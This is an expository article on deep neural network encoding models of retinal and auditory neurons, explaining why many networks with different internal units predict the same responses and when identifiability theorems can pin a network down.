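# Deep neural encoding models and biological mechanisms: the degeneracy problem

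## Encoding models, their channels and four kinds of match with a circuit

An encoding model is a mathematical function that predicts how a neuron will respond to a stimulus. To fit one, researchers present a long series of images or sounds, record when the neuron fires, and adjust the function until its output follows the firing. Many of the most accurate encoding models are now deep neural networks, which pass the stimulus through several layers of simple filtering and thresholding. Many networks with quite different internal parts can make the same predictions, a problem called degeneracy. So even when a network predicts well, researchers cannot conclude from that alone that its parts match the cells, synapses and computations in the animal's nervous tissue.

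Most of the evidence on this question comes from the retina, the thin sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye. Light acts on it directly, with no earlier neural stage. Electrodes can record the output of many of its cells at once, and more than a century of anatomy has given researchers a fairly good idea of the circuitry between input and output.

### The retina and its cell classes

Photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals and pass them to bipolar cells. Bipolar cells excite ganglion cells, which send brief electrical pulses (spikes) along the optic nerve to the brain. Horizontal cells and amacrine cells inhibit cells along this pathway, shaping the signals that get through. Modellers often call any cell between the input and the output an "interneuron", which in practice mainly means bipolar and amacrine cells.

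This simple plan includes many types of cell. The mouse retina has roughly 40 types of ganglion cell, more than 60 types of amacrine cell, and probably well over a hundred types of neuron in all (Karamanlis, Schreyer and Gollisch, 2022, *Retinal encoding of natural scenes*). What most of them do remains unclear.

Retinal cells also differ in which changes in brightness they respond to. An ON cell responds when its patch of the image gets brighter, an OFF cell when it gets darker, and an ON-OFF cell to both. Ichinose and Habib (2022), in *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system*, trace this difference to the synapse between photoreceptors and bipolar cells. Photoreceptors release the transmitter glutamate continuously in the dark and release less of it in the light. Glutamate excites OFF bipolar cells through their receptors, so they are active in the dark. ON bipolar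 cells have a different receptor, mGluR6, through which glutamate suppresses them, so they become active in the light. The bipolar cells pass these signals to ON and OFF ganglion cells in separate layers of the retina, and some ganglion cells receive both.

Recording only from ganglion cells reveals none of this machinery. The spikes of an ON-OFF cell show that it responds to both brightening and darkening, but they don't reveal the bipolar cells and receptors responsible. A model fitted to those spikes has its own components in place of these cells and receptors.

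### One filter and a threshold

Perhaps the most widely used encoding model is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model, which has a single filter followed by a single threshold-like function:

r = φ(K · x) = φ(K₁x₁ + K₂x₂ + …)

Here x lists the brightness of every pixel at every recent moment, K contains a weight for each entry, and φ turns the weighted sum into a predicted firing rate r, which cannot be negative.

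The LN model is attractive because its filter, K, can be inspected directly. Virgili and Marre (2025) explain in *Retinal processing of natural scenes* that K has the same format as the stimulus, so a researcher can print it as an image and see which pattern drives the cell. For a ganglion cell, this is often a small central spot with a surround of opposite sign. K also identifies every stimulus change that the model predicts the cell will ignore, namely those orthogonal to K, which leave the weighted sum and therefore the predicted response unchanged.

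K is also easy to estimate. The standard method, which *Functional characterization of retinal ganglion cells using tailored nonlinear modeling* sets out, is to show random flicker (white noise) and average the stimuli that came just before each spike. This works because the response depends only on the part of each stimulus that lies along K. In Gaussian white noise, the rest of the stimulus is independent of that part, so it averages to zero over many spikes and leaves a multiple of K. This holds for any φ except one that responds equally to both signs of its input, for which the whole average vanishes. The scale of K remains undetermined, since doubling K and making φ half as sensitive leaves the model's response unchanged.

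Even here, K describes the cell's function but not its wiring. A surround in K might come from horizontal cells or amacrine cells, and K combines their contributions.

The LN model also fails for many cells, for example when the light and dark bars of a striped grating swap places at regular intervals. The bars cancel over a cell's receptive field (the patch of the image to which the cell is sensitive), so a linear filter gives zero before and after each swap. Yet many ganglion cells fire at every swap, twice per cycle. The model has similar trouble with natural scenes. Virgili and Marre add that the estimated K changes with the kind of stimulus used to measure it, because the retina adapts.

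### Channels and readout

To cover such cases, modellers let the stimulus pass through several nonlinear steps before the final sum. Virgili and Marre write the general form as

r = φ(Σ K_c ψ_c(x))

Each ψ_c(x) is a channel, a nonlinear quantity that the model computes from the stimulus. The readout weights K_c combine the channels into the predicted response. A model of an ON-OFF ganglion cell needs at least two channels, such as max(0, k_ON · x) and max(0, k_OFF · x), where k_ON and k_OFF are filters for brightening and darkening. Without the thresholds at zero, the two filters would merge into one, because k_ON · x + k_OFF · x equals (k_ON + k_OFF) · x.

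The drawback is that K is now a list of weights on channels and no longer has the format of an image. Its meaning depends entirely on what the channels compute.

In a convolutional network, stacked filters and thresholds do that computing. McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, built an early example for the salamander retina. Their network had eight first-layer filters, each a small patch of weights over space and recent time. The network applies the same filter at every position in the image, which is what "convolutional" means, and sets negative results to zero. This gives eight maps of activity. A second layer applies new filters to those maps, producing sixteen kinds of unit, again at every position and again with a threshold. A final weighted sum for each ganglion cell, passed through a softened threshold,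 gives the predicted firing rate. Leaving out constants, each channel has the form

ψ_c(x) = max(0, Σ_b w_cb · max(0, k_b · x))

where the k_b are first-layer filters placed at particular positions and the w_cb are second-layer weights. (Engineers often use "channel" for a whole map; in the formula above, every position in the map counts separately.)

McIntosh and colleagues found that accuracy improved up to three layers, counting the final one, and then levelled off. The same group based a later three-layer network on the observation that the retina also has three stages of strong thresholding, at the terminals of bipolar cells, at the terminals of amacrine cells and at the spikes of ganglion cells. That is a reasonable motive for choosing the architecture, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular unit will do the job of any particular cell.

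The same design works outside vision. Pennington and David (2023), in *A convolutional neural network provides a generalizable model of natural sound coding*, used one set of shared layers and a separate readout for each neuron to model 849 neurons in ferret primary auditory cortex. Sharing layers is useful because data from all the neurons help to fit the same channels.

### Fitting, scoring and the noise limit

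Fitting starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to make the recorded spikes as probable as possible. Modellers usually assume that spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which a predicted count ŷ gives an observed count y the probability ŷ^y e^(−ŷ) / y!. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the term that does not depend on the model leaves ŷ − y log ŷ. Fitting minimises the time average of this quantity, summed over all recorded cells. This sum has no term for any interneuron, so fitting constrains the units in the middle of the network only through their effect on the output.

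A flexible model can also memorise chance features of its training data, so researchers score it on stimuli left out of the fit. For example, in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) trained a model on about 54 minutes of salamander data, used another 6 minutes to choose settings such as the number of layers, and tested it on a separate one-minute sequence shown to the retina five to ten times. They scored the model by the correlation between its prediction and the cell's average response over those repeats.

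The repeats matter because a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies, which limits the score that even a perfect model can reach. Suppose each response is a stimulus-driven signal with variance S plus independent noise with variance N. The average over M repeats then has variance S + N/M, and a model that predicts the signal exactly has a correlation of √(S / (S + N/M)) with that average. If the noise has four times the variance of the signal, the perfect model scores about 0.75 with five repeats and 0.91 with twenty. When a network is reported to perform "near the limit", that limit therefore depends on the number of repeats.

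Another option is to correct for the noise, which *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses* does by estimating S directly. It subtracts the variances of the M individual responses from the variance of their sum, then divides by M(M − 1), which cancels the noise terms and leaves S. The score is the covariance of the prediction and the average response, divided by √(S × variance of the prediction). A perfect model scores 1, apart from sampling error. This method treats all variability between repeats as noise, which may overstate the model's accuracy if some of that variability reflects inputs the experimenter did not control.

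On a corrected scale of this kind, the median score in Pennington and David's recordings from primary auditory cortex was 0.67 for their best type of convolutional network and 0.55 for an LN model that pooled data across neurons. In the retina, McIntosh and colleagues report that their networks' accuracy came close to the reliability of the cells for both natural scenes and white noise, while LN models fell far short. Because these gains in prediction are large, researchers want to know what is inside the networks.

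All these networks learn from neural responses. Other studies train a network on a task and compare it with the brain afterwards. Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny (2018), in *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code*, trained networks to classify objects in photographs. When the early layers had many units, those units came to prefer oriented edges. When they had very few, a restriction meant to mimic the limited number of fibres in the optic nerve, the units developed the centre-surround pattern of retinal ganglion cells. This resemblance is informative in itself because the training used no neural recordings, and it bears on why a retina might have such cells. A network fitted to ganglion cells resembles them at its output because it was trained to, so any evidence it offers about how the circuit works has to come from inside the network.

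### Four kinds of match

"The model matches the retina" can mean at least four things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

A functional match means that the model and the circuit give the same outputs for the same inputs, whether or not they produce them in the same way. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of a cash register, which one can describe as adding numbers without knowing whether it works in decimal or binary, or whether its parts are gears or silicon.

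In a retinal example, Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026, *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*) recorded from marmoset ganglion cells and compared two models. One divided the receptive field into subunits, which are small filters with a threshold each. Many researchers take these subunits to represent bipolar cells. The other model had no subunits. It computed the average brightness in the receptive field and the spread of brightness around that average, added the two with an adjustable weight, and applied an output function. For white noise, the simpler model did better for most cells. Its correlation with the data was, on average, 1.13 to 1.35 times that of the subunit model in midget and parasol cells (the best-known primate ganglion cells), and the advantage was larger in a mixed group of large OFF cells.

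A model can predict well without any part that represents a bipolar cell, but this does not show that the marmoset retina has no subunits. Sridhar and colleagues think that the sensitivity to contrast arises where bipolar cells feed into ganglion cells. They also point out that the subunit model had more parameters to fit from limited data, and that other fitting methods might have worked better for it.

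A subspace match means that the model and the circuit depend on the same set of stimulus dimensions, where a dimension is a pattern that one can add to the stimulus in larger or smaller amounts. A model can predict responses well on a limited set of stimuli without having even this kind of match. For example, one LN model of a ganglion cell might have a centre with total weight 1 and no surround, while another has a centre with total weight 3 and a surround with total weight −2. Their weighted sums are equal under uniform light of any brightness, so the two models agree on full-field flicker. A spot that covers only the centre distinguishes them, because the second model's sum is then three times as large. Two models that agreed on every possible stimulus would have to depend on the same dimensions, but no experiment shows every possible stimulus.

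A response match is more demanding because it requires a single unit to respond as a single recorded cell or cell type does. McFarland, Cui and Butts (2013), in *Inferring Nonlinear Neuronal Computation Based on Physiologically Plausible Inputs*, show how it can fail even when the subspace is right. They simulated an ON-OFF ganglion cell with one ON filter and one OFF filter, each followed by a threshold, and then analysed its spikes without using their knowledge of this structure. The spike-triggered average, a standard method, returned a filter that looked like the average of the two true ones. A second method, which finds directions in which the spike-triggering stimuli are unusually spread out, returned another mixture of the two. The recovered filters defined a plane that contained the true filters, but neither matched the ON or the OFF filter.

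Let a and b be the outputs of the true filters, and let u = a + b and v = a − b. Then a = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2, so any response that depends on a and b can equally well be written in terms of u and v. An investigator who took u and v for the outputs of two types of bipolar cell would correctly identify the plane spanned by the true filters but misidentify the cells.

In a causal match, removing or altering a unit changes the model's output as removing or altering the corresponding cell changes the circuit's. Similar responses do not guarantee this. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found units in their network that correlate closely with individual bipolar and amacrine cells, but they note that cells with similar responses may have different targets. Suppose two amacrine cells respond identically, but one inhibits a ganglion cell directly and the other inhibits only other amacrine cells.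 A single unit could match both recordings, but silencing each cell would have a different effect, and deleting the unit could reproduce at most one of those effects.

The clearest example of what a causal match would require is the circuit for direction selectivity, the preference of some ganglion cells for motion in one direction over the opposite one. Starburst amacrine cells provide inhibition in this circuit and also inhibit one another. Virgili and Marre describe 2016 experiments by Chen and colleagues on the synapses between ON starburst cells. The ON pathway needs these synapses for direction selectivity when a bar moves over a noisy background, but not when the background is plain. In a network with a causal match, deleting the corresponding connections would do considerable harm to direction selectivity on the noisy background and little harm on the plain one. Someone who tested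 only plain backgrounds might conclude that the synapses have no role in direction selectivity and accept a model without them.

### Two senses of degeneracy

The word "degeneracy" has two meanings. Model degeneracy means that many different models predict the same data equally well, so an investigator cannot use those data to choose between them. Biological degeneracy means that different real circuits perform the same function, which would be true even if an investigator could see every synapse.

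Pennington and David's auditory models come close to the first sense. One network filters sound over time and sums across frequencies. Another slides small filters over time and frequency together, as image-recognition networks do over the height and width of a picture. For one example neuron, the two networks' predictions correlated with the response at 0.812 and 0.800. The neuron has only one mechanism, but these scores hardly help to choose between the two designs.

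Detecting the orientation of an edge is an example of the second sense, because different animals perform this similar function with different circuits. Ichinose and Habib report that in cats and tree shrews, the preference for an orientation follows from how ON and OFF regions line up in the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. In mice and rabbits, the preference appears to arise earlier, in ganglion cells of the retina.

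A weaker case is the escape of mice from a looming shadow, which seems to involve at least two types of ganglion cell. Virgili and Marre mention that one type may matter more for detecting the shadow and the other for encoding its speed. If so, the two types are not interchangeable, and this is not really a case of degeneracy.

The two senses are easy to confuse. If networks fitted to two retinas contain different units, the retinas may differ, or the fits may have reached different but equally good solutions. Refitting the same recording from several random starting points helps, because any differences between those fits cannot come from the animal. Even a very simple model can leave a similar ambiguity. In Sridhar and colleagues' white-noise data, adding the contrast term improved predictions for OFF parasol cells by an average of 16 per cent in one dataset and 2 per cent in the other.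 They could not tell whether the gap came from experimental variability or from a difference in where on the retina the tissue was taken.

### The problem as Virgili and Marre put it

Virgili and Marre point out that, for a given neural response and a fixed number of channels, many choices of the channels ψ_c(x) and weights K_c in the formula for channels and readout yield equivalent results. They name three consequences: overfitting, unclear mechanism and unclear function.

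A flexible model can overfit, which means it fits noise or coincidences in the training data. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty or restriction that favours some solutions over others, but in a deep network it is often hard to say which ones. Overfitting is probably the least worrying of the three problems. McIntosh and colleagues found that their network, with about 150,000 parameters, overfitted less than LN models with about 4,000. Trained on 25 minutes of data, it predicted held-out responses better than an LN model trained on the full hour. Testing a model on new stimuli can also reveal overfitting.

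A modelled cell's function may be impossible to describe in simple terms. An LN filter shows the preferred stimulus and everything the cell ignores. For a deep network, researchers can search for the images that most excite a model cell, which sometimes yields a compact description, but Virgili and Marre stress that there is no guarantee one exists. This problem seems to come as much from complexity as from degeneracy, because even if only one set of channels fit the data, that set might be too complicated to summarise.

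If several sets of channels predict the same responses, the fit gives no reason to identify one set, rather than another, with the retina's bipolar and amacrine cells. Scoring on held-out stimuli helps guard against overfitting, but models that make the same predictions for those stimuli get the same score. More data will eliminate models whose predictions differ somewhere, but even an endless, noiseless recording of the ganglion cell could not distinguish models that compute the same output for every possible stimulus.

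## Why different channels can give identical predictions

Two models give the same output for every stimulus if their formulas are algebraically equivalent. Several transformations produce equivalent versions of the networks that modellers fit to neurons. Reordering and rescaling the units are fairly harmless, but other transformations add inhibition that the original model lacked, or replace an ON unit with an OFF unit, without changing any prediction.

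### Reordering and scaling

In a network with a single layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each channel computes ψ_c(x) = max(0, k_c · x + b_c), where k_c is its filter and the constant b_c shifts its threshold. The prediction depends only on the sum K₁ψ₁ + K₂ψ₂ + …, where K_c is the readout weight of channel c. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so swapping channels 1 and 2, along with their filters, constants and readout weights, leaves the prediction unchanged.

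A layer of n units has n! possible orderings. In McIntosh and colleagues' retinal network, the eight kinds of first-layer unit can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and the sixteen kinds of second-layer unit in about 21 trillion. The order has no anatomical meaning, but it matters when researchers compare two fits. Unit 3 in one network need not correspond to unit 3 in another, so researchers have to match the units before they can check whether the networks agree.

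Scaling works because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any positive c. A modeller can multiply a unit's filter and constant by c and divide its readout weight by c without changing the output. For example, doubling a unit's activity from 5 to 10 and halving its readout weight from 0.6 to 0.3 leaves its contribution to the sum at 3. Each hidden unit has one positive scaling factor that can be chosen freely, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains. Scaling fails for S-shaped functions such as tanh, because doubling the input does not double the output. But since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a modeller can reverse the signs of a tanh unit's filter, constant and readout weight without changing its contribution.

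A large readout weight is therefore poor evidence for a strong synapse, because only the combination of activity and weight affects the prediction. The fitting procedure may even affect how the two are divided, since many procedures penalise the sum of squared weights. If the squares of a unit's incoming weights add up to p and those of its outgoing weights to q, multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c changes the penalty to c²p + q/c², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. The fit then tends towards balanced weights, whatever the strengths of the real synapses. Scaling does not change a response match measured by correlation, because multiplying a unit's activity by a positive constant leaves its correlation with a recorded cell unchanged.

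### Mixing the channels

A more troublesome equivalence combines channels with one another. Write the channels as a list ψ(x) and the readout weights as a list K. Choose any invertible matrix A, replace the channels with Aψ(x), and replace the readout with A^(−T)K, where A^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new sum is

(A^(−T)K) · (Aψ) = KᵀA^(−1)Aψ = K · ψ

so the prediction is the same for every stimulus.

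Suppose a is the output of an ON channel, b is the output of an OFF channel, and neither is ever negative. The ganglion cell depends on the ON channel alone, so K = (1, 0). Now define the mixed channels p = 2a + b and q = a + 2b. The readout that compensates is (2/3, −1/3), because

(2/3)(2a + b) − (1/3)(a + 2b) = a.

When a = 3 and b = 0, the mixed channels are 6 and 3, and the output is 4 − 1 = 3. When a = 0 and b = 3, the channels are 3 and 6, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

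The original model suggests a ganglion cell that receives excitation from ON bipolar cells and no input from the OFF pathway. The mixed model suggests two kinds of ON-OFF interneuron, one exciting the ganglion cell and one inhibiting it. An investigator might then look for that inhibition, even though it came from the choice of A.

This works only if the model class (the set of functions the chosen architecture can compute) contains the mixed channels. A network with one hidden layer generally cannot compute 2a + b in a single unit, because the sum of two rectified quantities with different filters has two thresholds and a rectified unit has only one. A unit in a second hidden layer can easily compute it, because a and b are never negative and so max(0, 2a + b) equals 2a + b. A mixture such as a − b is harder, because a rectified unit would set its negative values to zero.

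Recording more ganglion cells narrows the possible channels, but only up to a point. One cell's responses constrain only one weighted sum of the channels. Suppose a model has C channels, and a researcher records enough ganglion cells, with sufficiently different readouts, to solve for all C channels from the sums. Any other model with C channels that predicts every cell perfectly must then have channels that are an invertible mixture of these. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a similar result for the final layers of networks with identical behaviour, up to added constants and under standard assumptions that exclude degenerate cases. Recording still more cells cannot rule out any of these mixtures, because the same A works for all cells once each cell's readout has the matching change. To choose among the mixtures, a modeller has to restrict what the channels may compute.

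### Rotating squared filters

Complex cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge at any of several positions. Researchers often model them by adding up squared filter outputs. Because the outputs are squared, different sets of filters can give the same sum for every image.

Let x = (x₁, x₂) be the contrasts of two neighbouring patches of an image. An "upright" model has channels (w₁ · x)² and (w₂ · x)² with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and adds them with equal weights. A "rotated" model does the same with w₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and w₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). For the stimulus x = (3, 4), the numbers are:

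| Model | (w₁ · x)² | (w₂ · x)² | Sum | Sum with the w₁ channel silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 9 | 16 | 25 | 16 |
| Rotated | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The sums agree for every other stimulus too. The rotated channels expand to

(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)² = 0.36x₁² + 0.96x₁x₂ + 0.64x₂²
(−0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂)² = 0.64x₁² − 0.96x₁x₂ + 0.36x₂²

and the products x₁x₂ cancel, leaving x₁² + x₂². This is not a case of mixing by a matrix A, since no weighted sum of x₁² and x₂² contains a term x₁x₂. The change happens before the squaring. If the rows of a matrix W are the filters, the output is xᵀWᵀWx, and any rotation Q of the filters leaves WᵀW alone. Two filters have one free angle, and n filters have n(n − 1)/2.

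If each channel is interpreted as a cell, the upright model has two cells, each connected to one patch, while the rotated model has one cell that adds the patches and another that compares them. Both models depend on the same two stimulus dimensions, so each could have a subspace match with a real circuit, but they could not both have a response match or a causal match with it. The two channels also contribute 9 and 16 to the response in one model and 25 and 0 in the other.

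Unequal readout weights do not remove the ambiguity. The output 2x₁² + x₂² is the same as (√2x₁)² + x₂², and a modeller can rotate those two rescaled filters just as before, although the new filters are no longer perpendicular. Requiring perpendicular filters of length one would make the answer unique in this case, but there is no particular reason for the filters of real interneurons to be perpendicular.

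However, this equivalence depends on squaring. With fourth powers, the upright model gives 81 + 256 = 337 for the same stimulus, while the rotated model gives 625. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, mention several recent proofs that when deep networks raise their units' inputs to a high enough power, the network's function generally determines its weights up to reordering and scaling.

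### Swapping ON for OFF

Rectified units have their own peculiar identity:

max(z, 0) = z + max(−z, 0).

For any number z, max(z, 0) = z + max(−z, 0). If z = 3, both sides equal 3. If z = −2, the left side is 0 and the right side is −2 + 2 = 0. When z measures brightening, an ON pathway is therefore equivalent to an OFF pathway plus a linear pathway, which has no threshold.

The ON version suggests that ON bipolar cells drive the ganglion cell and that darkening has no effect. The linear-plus-OFF version suggests that one group of cells signals both brightening and darkening, while OFF bipolar cells cancel the linear pathway's negative response to darkening. Deleting the ON channel from the ON version abolishes the response, but deleting the linear channel from the other version leaves max(−z, 0), so the model cell responds to darkening instead of brightening. A physiologist who took the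 linear-plus-OFF version literally would predict this reversal in the real retina, but an experiment might not show it.

If the model class includes a linear path from the stimulus to the output, this swap is always possible, because the linear path can absorb the extra term K_c z for any filter and weight. Each channel can be ON or OFF independently, so a model with eight channels has 256 equivalent versions.

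Networks for the retina usually have rectified units throughout and no explicit linear path, but a rectified unit can act as a linear path. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) point out in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* that the second layer receives only non-negative inputs, because the first layer has removed the negative values. A second-layer unit whose weights and constant are all positive never switches off, so it is linear in its inputs and can compensate when another unit in the layer changes sign.

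For instance, let h₁ be the output of an ON unit at one spot and h₂ the output of an OFF unit at a neighbouring spot. Then

max(0, h₁ − h₂) + (2h₁ + 2h₂) = max(0, h₂ − h₁) + (3h₁ + h₂).

With h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, both sides equal 10; with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3, both equal 8. In the network on the left, the ON spot excites an interneuron and the OFF spot inhibits it. In the network on the right, these effects are reversed. Each network has two second-layer units and needs both. The networks can remain equivalent after small changes to the weights because the unit that is always active can compensate for them.

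The linear terms can also cancel without any linear unit. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give an example with three rectified units whose filters, (0, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), sum to zero. For x = (3, 4), the filter outputs are 8, −1 and −7, so only the first unit is active, with an activity of 8. Reversing all three filters silences that unit and gives the other two activities of 1 and 7, which also total 8. The totals match for every stimulus because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, and the three values of z always sum to zero.

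Constants make a similar exchange possible with only two units. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, use the identity

max(0, −x) + max(0, x − 1) = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x) − 1.

If x is brightness on some scale, the left side can be read as an OFF cell and an ON cell that are both silent between 0 and 1. The right side can be read as an ON cell and an OFF cell that are both active in that range, plus a steady inhibition of 1 that cancels their combined output there. With a baseline firing rate of 2 added to each model, both predict 2 at x = 0.5. Deleting the ON cell from each leaves the first model's prediction at that point unchanged but lowers the second's to 1.5.

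### When the function does fix the network

These examples are arguably contrived, since the three filters must cancel exactly and the rotation needs exact squares. Ordinary networks may have no such equivalents, in which case perfect knowledge of the input-output function would reveal the units. Mathematicians call this problem identifiability. A network is identifiable if every other network with the same function differs from it only by trivial changes, such as reordering and scaling. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the simple example of networks of Gaussian bumps, in which reordering is the only change that preserves the function.

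Sussmann (1992) gave conditions under which the smallest network of S-shaped units that computes a function is unique. Other versions can exist when a network contains redundant units. Fefferman (1994) studied deep networks of tanh units in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues summarise his result as showing that, under a few generic conditions on the weights, two such networks with the same function have the same architecture and weights, apart from reordering and sign flips.

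*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) showed how to recover a network of rectified units from its output, using the places where the function bends. For example, the graph of the one-input, one-unit network f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x − 4) is flat up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 6. The location of the bend gives the unit's threshold, and the change of slope gives the product of its filter weight, 2, and its readout weight, 3. The two weights cannot be recovered separately, because multiplying 2x − 4 by any positive number and dividing 3 by the same number leaves the function unchanged.

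With many inputs and many units, the output is still linear as long as no unit switches on or off. Rolnick and Körding draw a long line through the space of stimuli, compute the output at points along it, and repeatedly subdivide it to locate where the slope changes. At each of these points, some unit is exactly at its threshold. They then find other nearby points where the slope changes and fit a flat surface (a hyperplane) through them.

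Next they check whether that surface continues straight across the whole space, as it does for a first-layer unit, which switches at the hyperplane k · x + b = 0. Counting the complete hyperplanes gives the number of first-layer units, and their equations give the filters, up to scale and sign.

The boundary of a deeper unit has kinks. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and let a second-layer unit compute max(0, h₁ + 0.5h₂ − 1). While x₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and the unit's boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1. Once x₂ becomes positive, the boundary slants along x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1. It turns where h₂ switches on, and the angle of the turn gives the weight 0.5. Rolnick and Körding follow boundaries from kink to kink to find the weights between layers. They settle the signs left open in the previous layer by requiring one set of weights to account for the output in many different regions.

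Rolnick and Körding tried the method on small networks, including some trained to recognise handwritten digits, and recovered weights very accurately, though they sometimes missed a small fraction of those in the second layer. They also relate the method to neuroscience, where an experimenter may be able to record complex cells but not the simple cells that provide their input. They compare their approach to experiments by Heggelund (1981), who used stimuli that pushed neurons over threshold one at a time.

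More recent proofs strengthen the objection. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, shows that in networks with one hidden layer, the identity behind the ON/OFF swap is the only source of equivalences beyond the immediate ones. An arbitrarily small change to the weights of any such network can give one whose function determines its weights up to reordering and scaling. For example, if the three balanced filters above no longer summed to zero, reversing them all would change the output. Grillo and Montúfar prove that every deep architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has identifiable networks, and that these remain identifiable after small changes to their weights.

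Exact degeneracy is not inevitable. If a retina were a network of the right kind of rectified units, its complete input-output function could in principle reveal those units.

### What the theorems require

All these results assume exact knowledge of the function. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues need to know it throughout some solid region of stimulus space, so a finite set of stimuli is not enough. Rolnick and Körding need to be able to query the network at any input, and they acknowledge that noise in the output would defeat their method, which is a problem for spike recordings. Close agreement is also much weaker than exact agreement. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that, for networks with at least three units in the first hidden layer, functions can approach zero while every set of weights that produces them grows without limit.

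The stimuli must also span a wide enough range to reveal each threshold. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues illustrate this with max(0, x + a) − a. For any positive a, this equals x whenever x is at least 1. If an experiment uses no stimuli below 1, every positive a fits perfectly, even though the models predict different responses to darker stimuli.

Sometimes a later stage hides a threshold from every stimulus. Another of their examples amounts to a bipolar cell in series with a ganglion cell:

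max(0, max(0, x + a) − 1 − a) = max(0, x − 1).

The first stage has its threshold at x = −a, but the second stage stays silent until x reaches 1, so the output is the same for every positive a. In this circuit, no recording of the ganglion cell, however long, can locate the bipolar cell's threshold. If the ganglion cell had other inputs, a researcher could use them to bring it above threshold first, and its output would then bend at the bipolar cell's threshold. Gegenfurtner and colleagues proved a theorem with essentially this condition: if some second-layer unit is active somewhere along a first-layer boundary, all generic networks with the same function share that boundary.

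The last group of premises concerns redundant units and architecture. For one hidden layer, Stock and Gribonval show that the function on some bounded region fixes the network if and only if two conditions hold. No two units may have proportional filters and constants, and no group of units may have filters that add up to zero after weighting by the readout. For deeper networks, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues compare two networks with the same number of layers and units, and require that no layer be wider than the one before it. Rolnick and Körding allow wider layers and can recover the architecture, but they require the boundaries of every two connected units to intersect. Their method does not apply to networks with pooling layers, which combine neighbouring units, for example by taking the largest value.

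These premises exclude most of the troublesome examples above:

- Squared units are neither tanh nor rectified, so the rotation lies outside all four of the theorems by Sussmann, Fefferman, Rolnick and Körding, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues.
- An explicit linear path from stimulus to output is not part of the layered architectures in those theorems.
- The unit that computes 2h₁ + 2h₂ never switches, so it has no boundary to find. The same is true of a later unit that computes the mixture 2a + b, except where both inputs are zero.
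- The three balanced filters cannot be linearly independent in a space of two dimensions, as Bona-Pellissier and colleagues require. For Rolnick and Körding, they belong to a negligible set of exceptions.

Reordering and scaling remain, because the theorems allow them from the start.

There is no mathematical guarantee that fitted networks nearly always meet the premises. The "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, and a single architecture can have both identifiable and non-identifiable networks. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that networks with no extra equivalences occupy a positive share of the space of possible weights, and Rolnick and Körding show that networks with extra equivalences do too. Removing redundant units does not always make a network identifiable, since Grillo and Montúfar construct networks in which every unit is necessary but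 a continuous range of weights gives the same function.

Checking a network one stage at a time is also not enough. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks that are not identifiable as a whole, even though each pair of consecutive layers is. They also give an efficient way to decide whether two networks compute the same function, for a class with two hidden layers and restricted widths. A modeller can inspect a fitted network's weights for units that never switch or filters that cancel, but cannot check the retina for these from recordings alone.

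### A unique network outside the right class

Even a network that met every premise of the theorems might not resemble the retinal circuit. The theorems show that no other network in the same class computes the same function, so they can identify the retina's parts only if the retina also belongs to that class.

Suppose one laboratory fits a tanh network to a retina, another fits a network of rectified units, and both predict the responses so well that no feasible experiment finds an error. Fefferman's theorem might establish that the tanh network is unique, and Rolnick and Körding's might do the same for the rectified one, but the two networks would still have different units. Their functions cannot be identical if one is smooth and the other has bends, but the difference could be too small to measure. Both laboratories would then have a proof of uniqueness, even though at most one of their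 networks could have the retina's actual components.

Suppose a cell receives a positive input x and excites an inhibitory neighbour, which subtracts the cell's own response r from its input. Once this feedback loop has settled, r = x − r, so r = x/2. A feedforward network with one rectified unit gives the same response, max(0, 0.5x), and this solution is unique up to scaling among one-unit networks. No part of the network corresponds to the inhibitory neighbour. For x = 10, the real circuit responds with 5, and silencing the neighbour raises the response to 10. The network cannot be used to predict this increase because its weight of 0.5 already includes the effect of the inhibition.

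Virgili and Marre raise a related worry about models that derive a retina's properties by optimising a goal, such as transmitting information efficiently. The optimisation may have several solutions, and the real retina may not match any of them.

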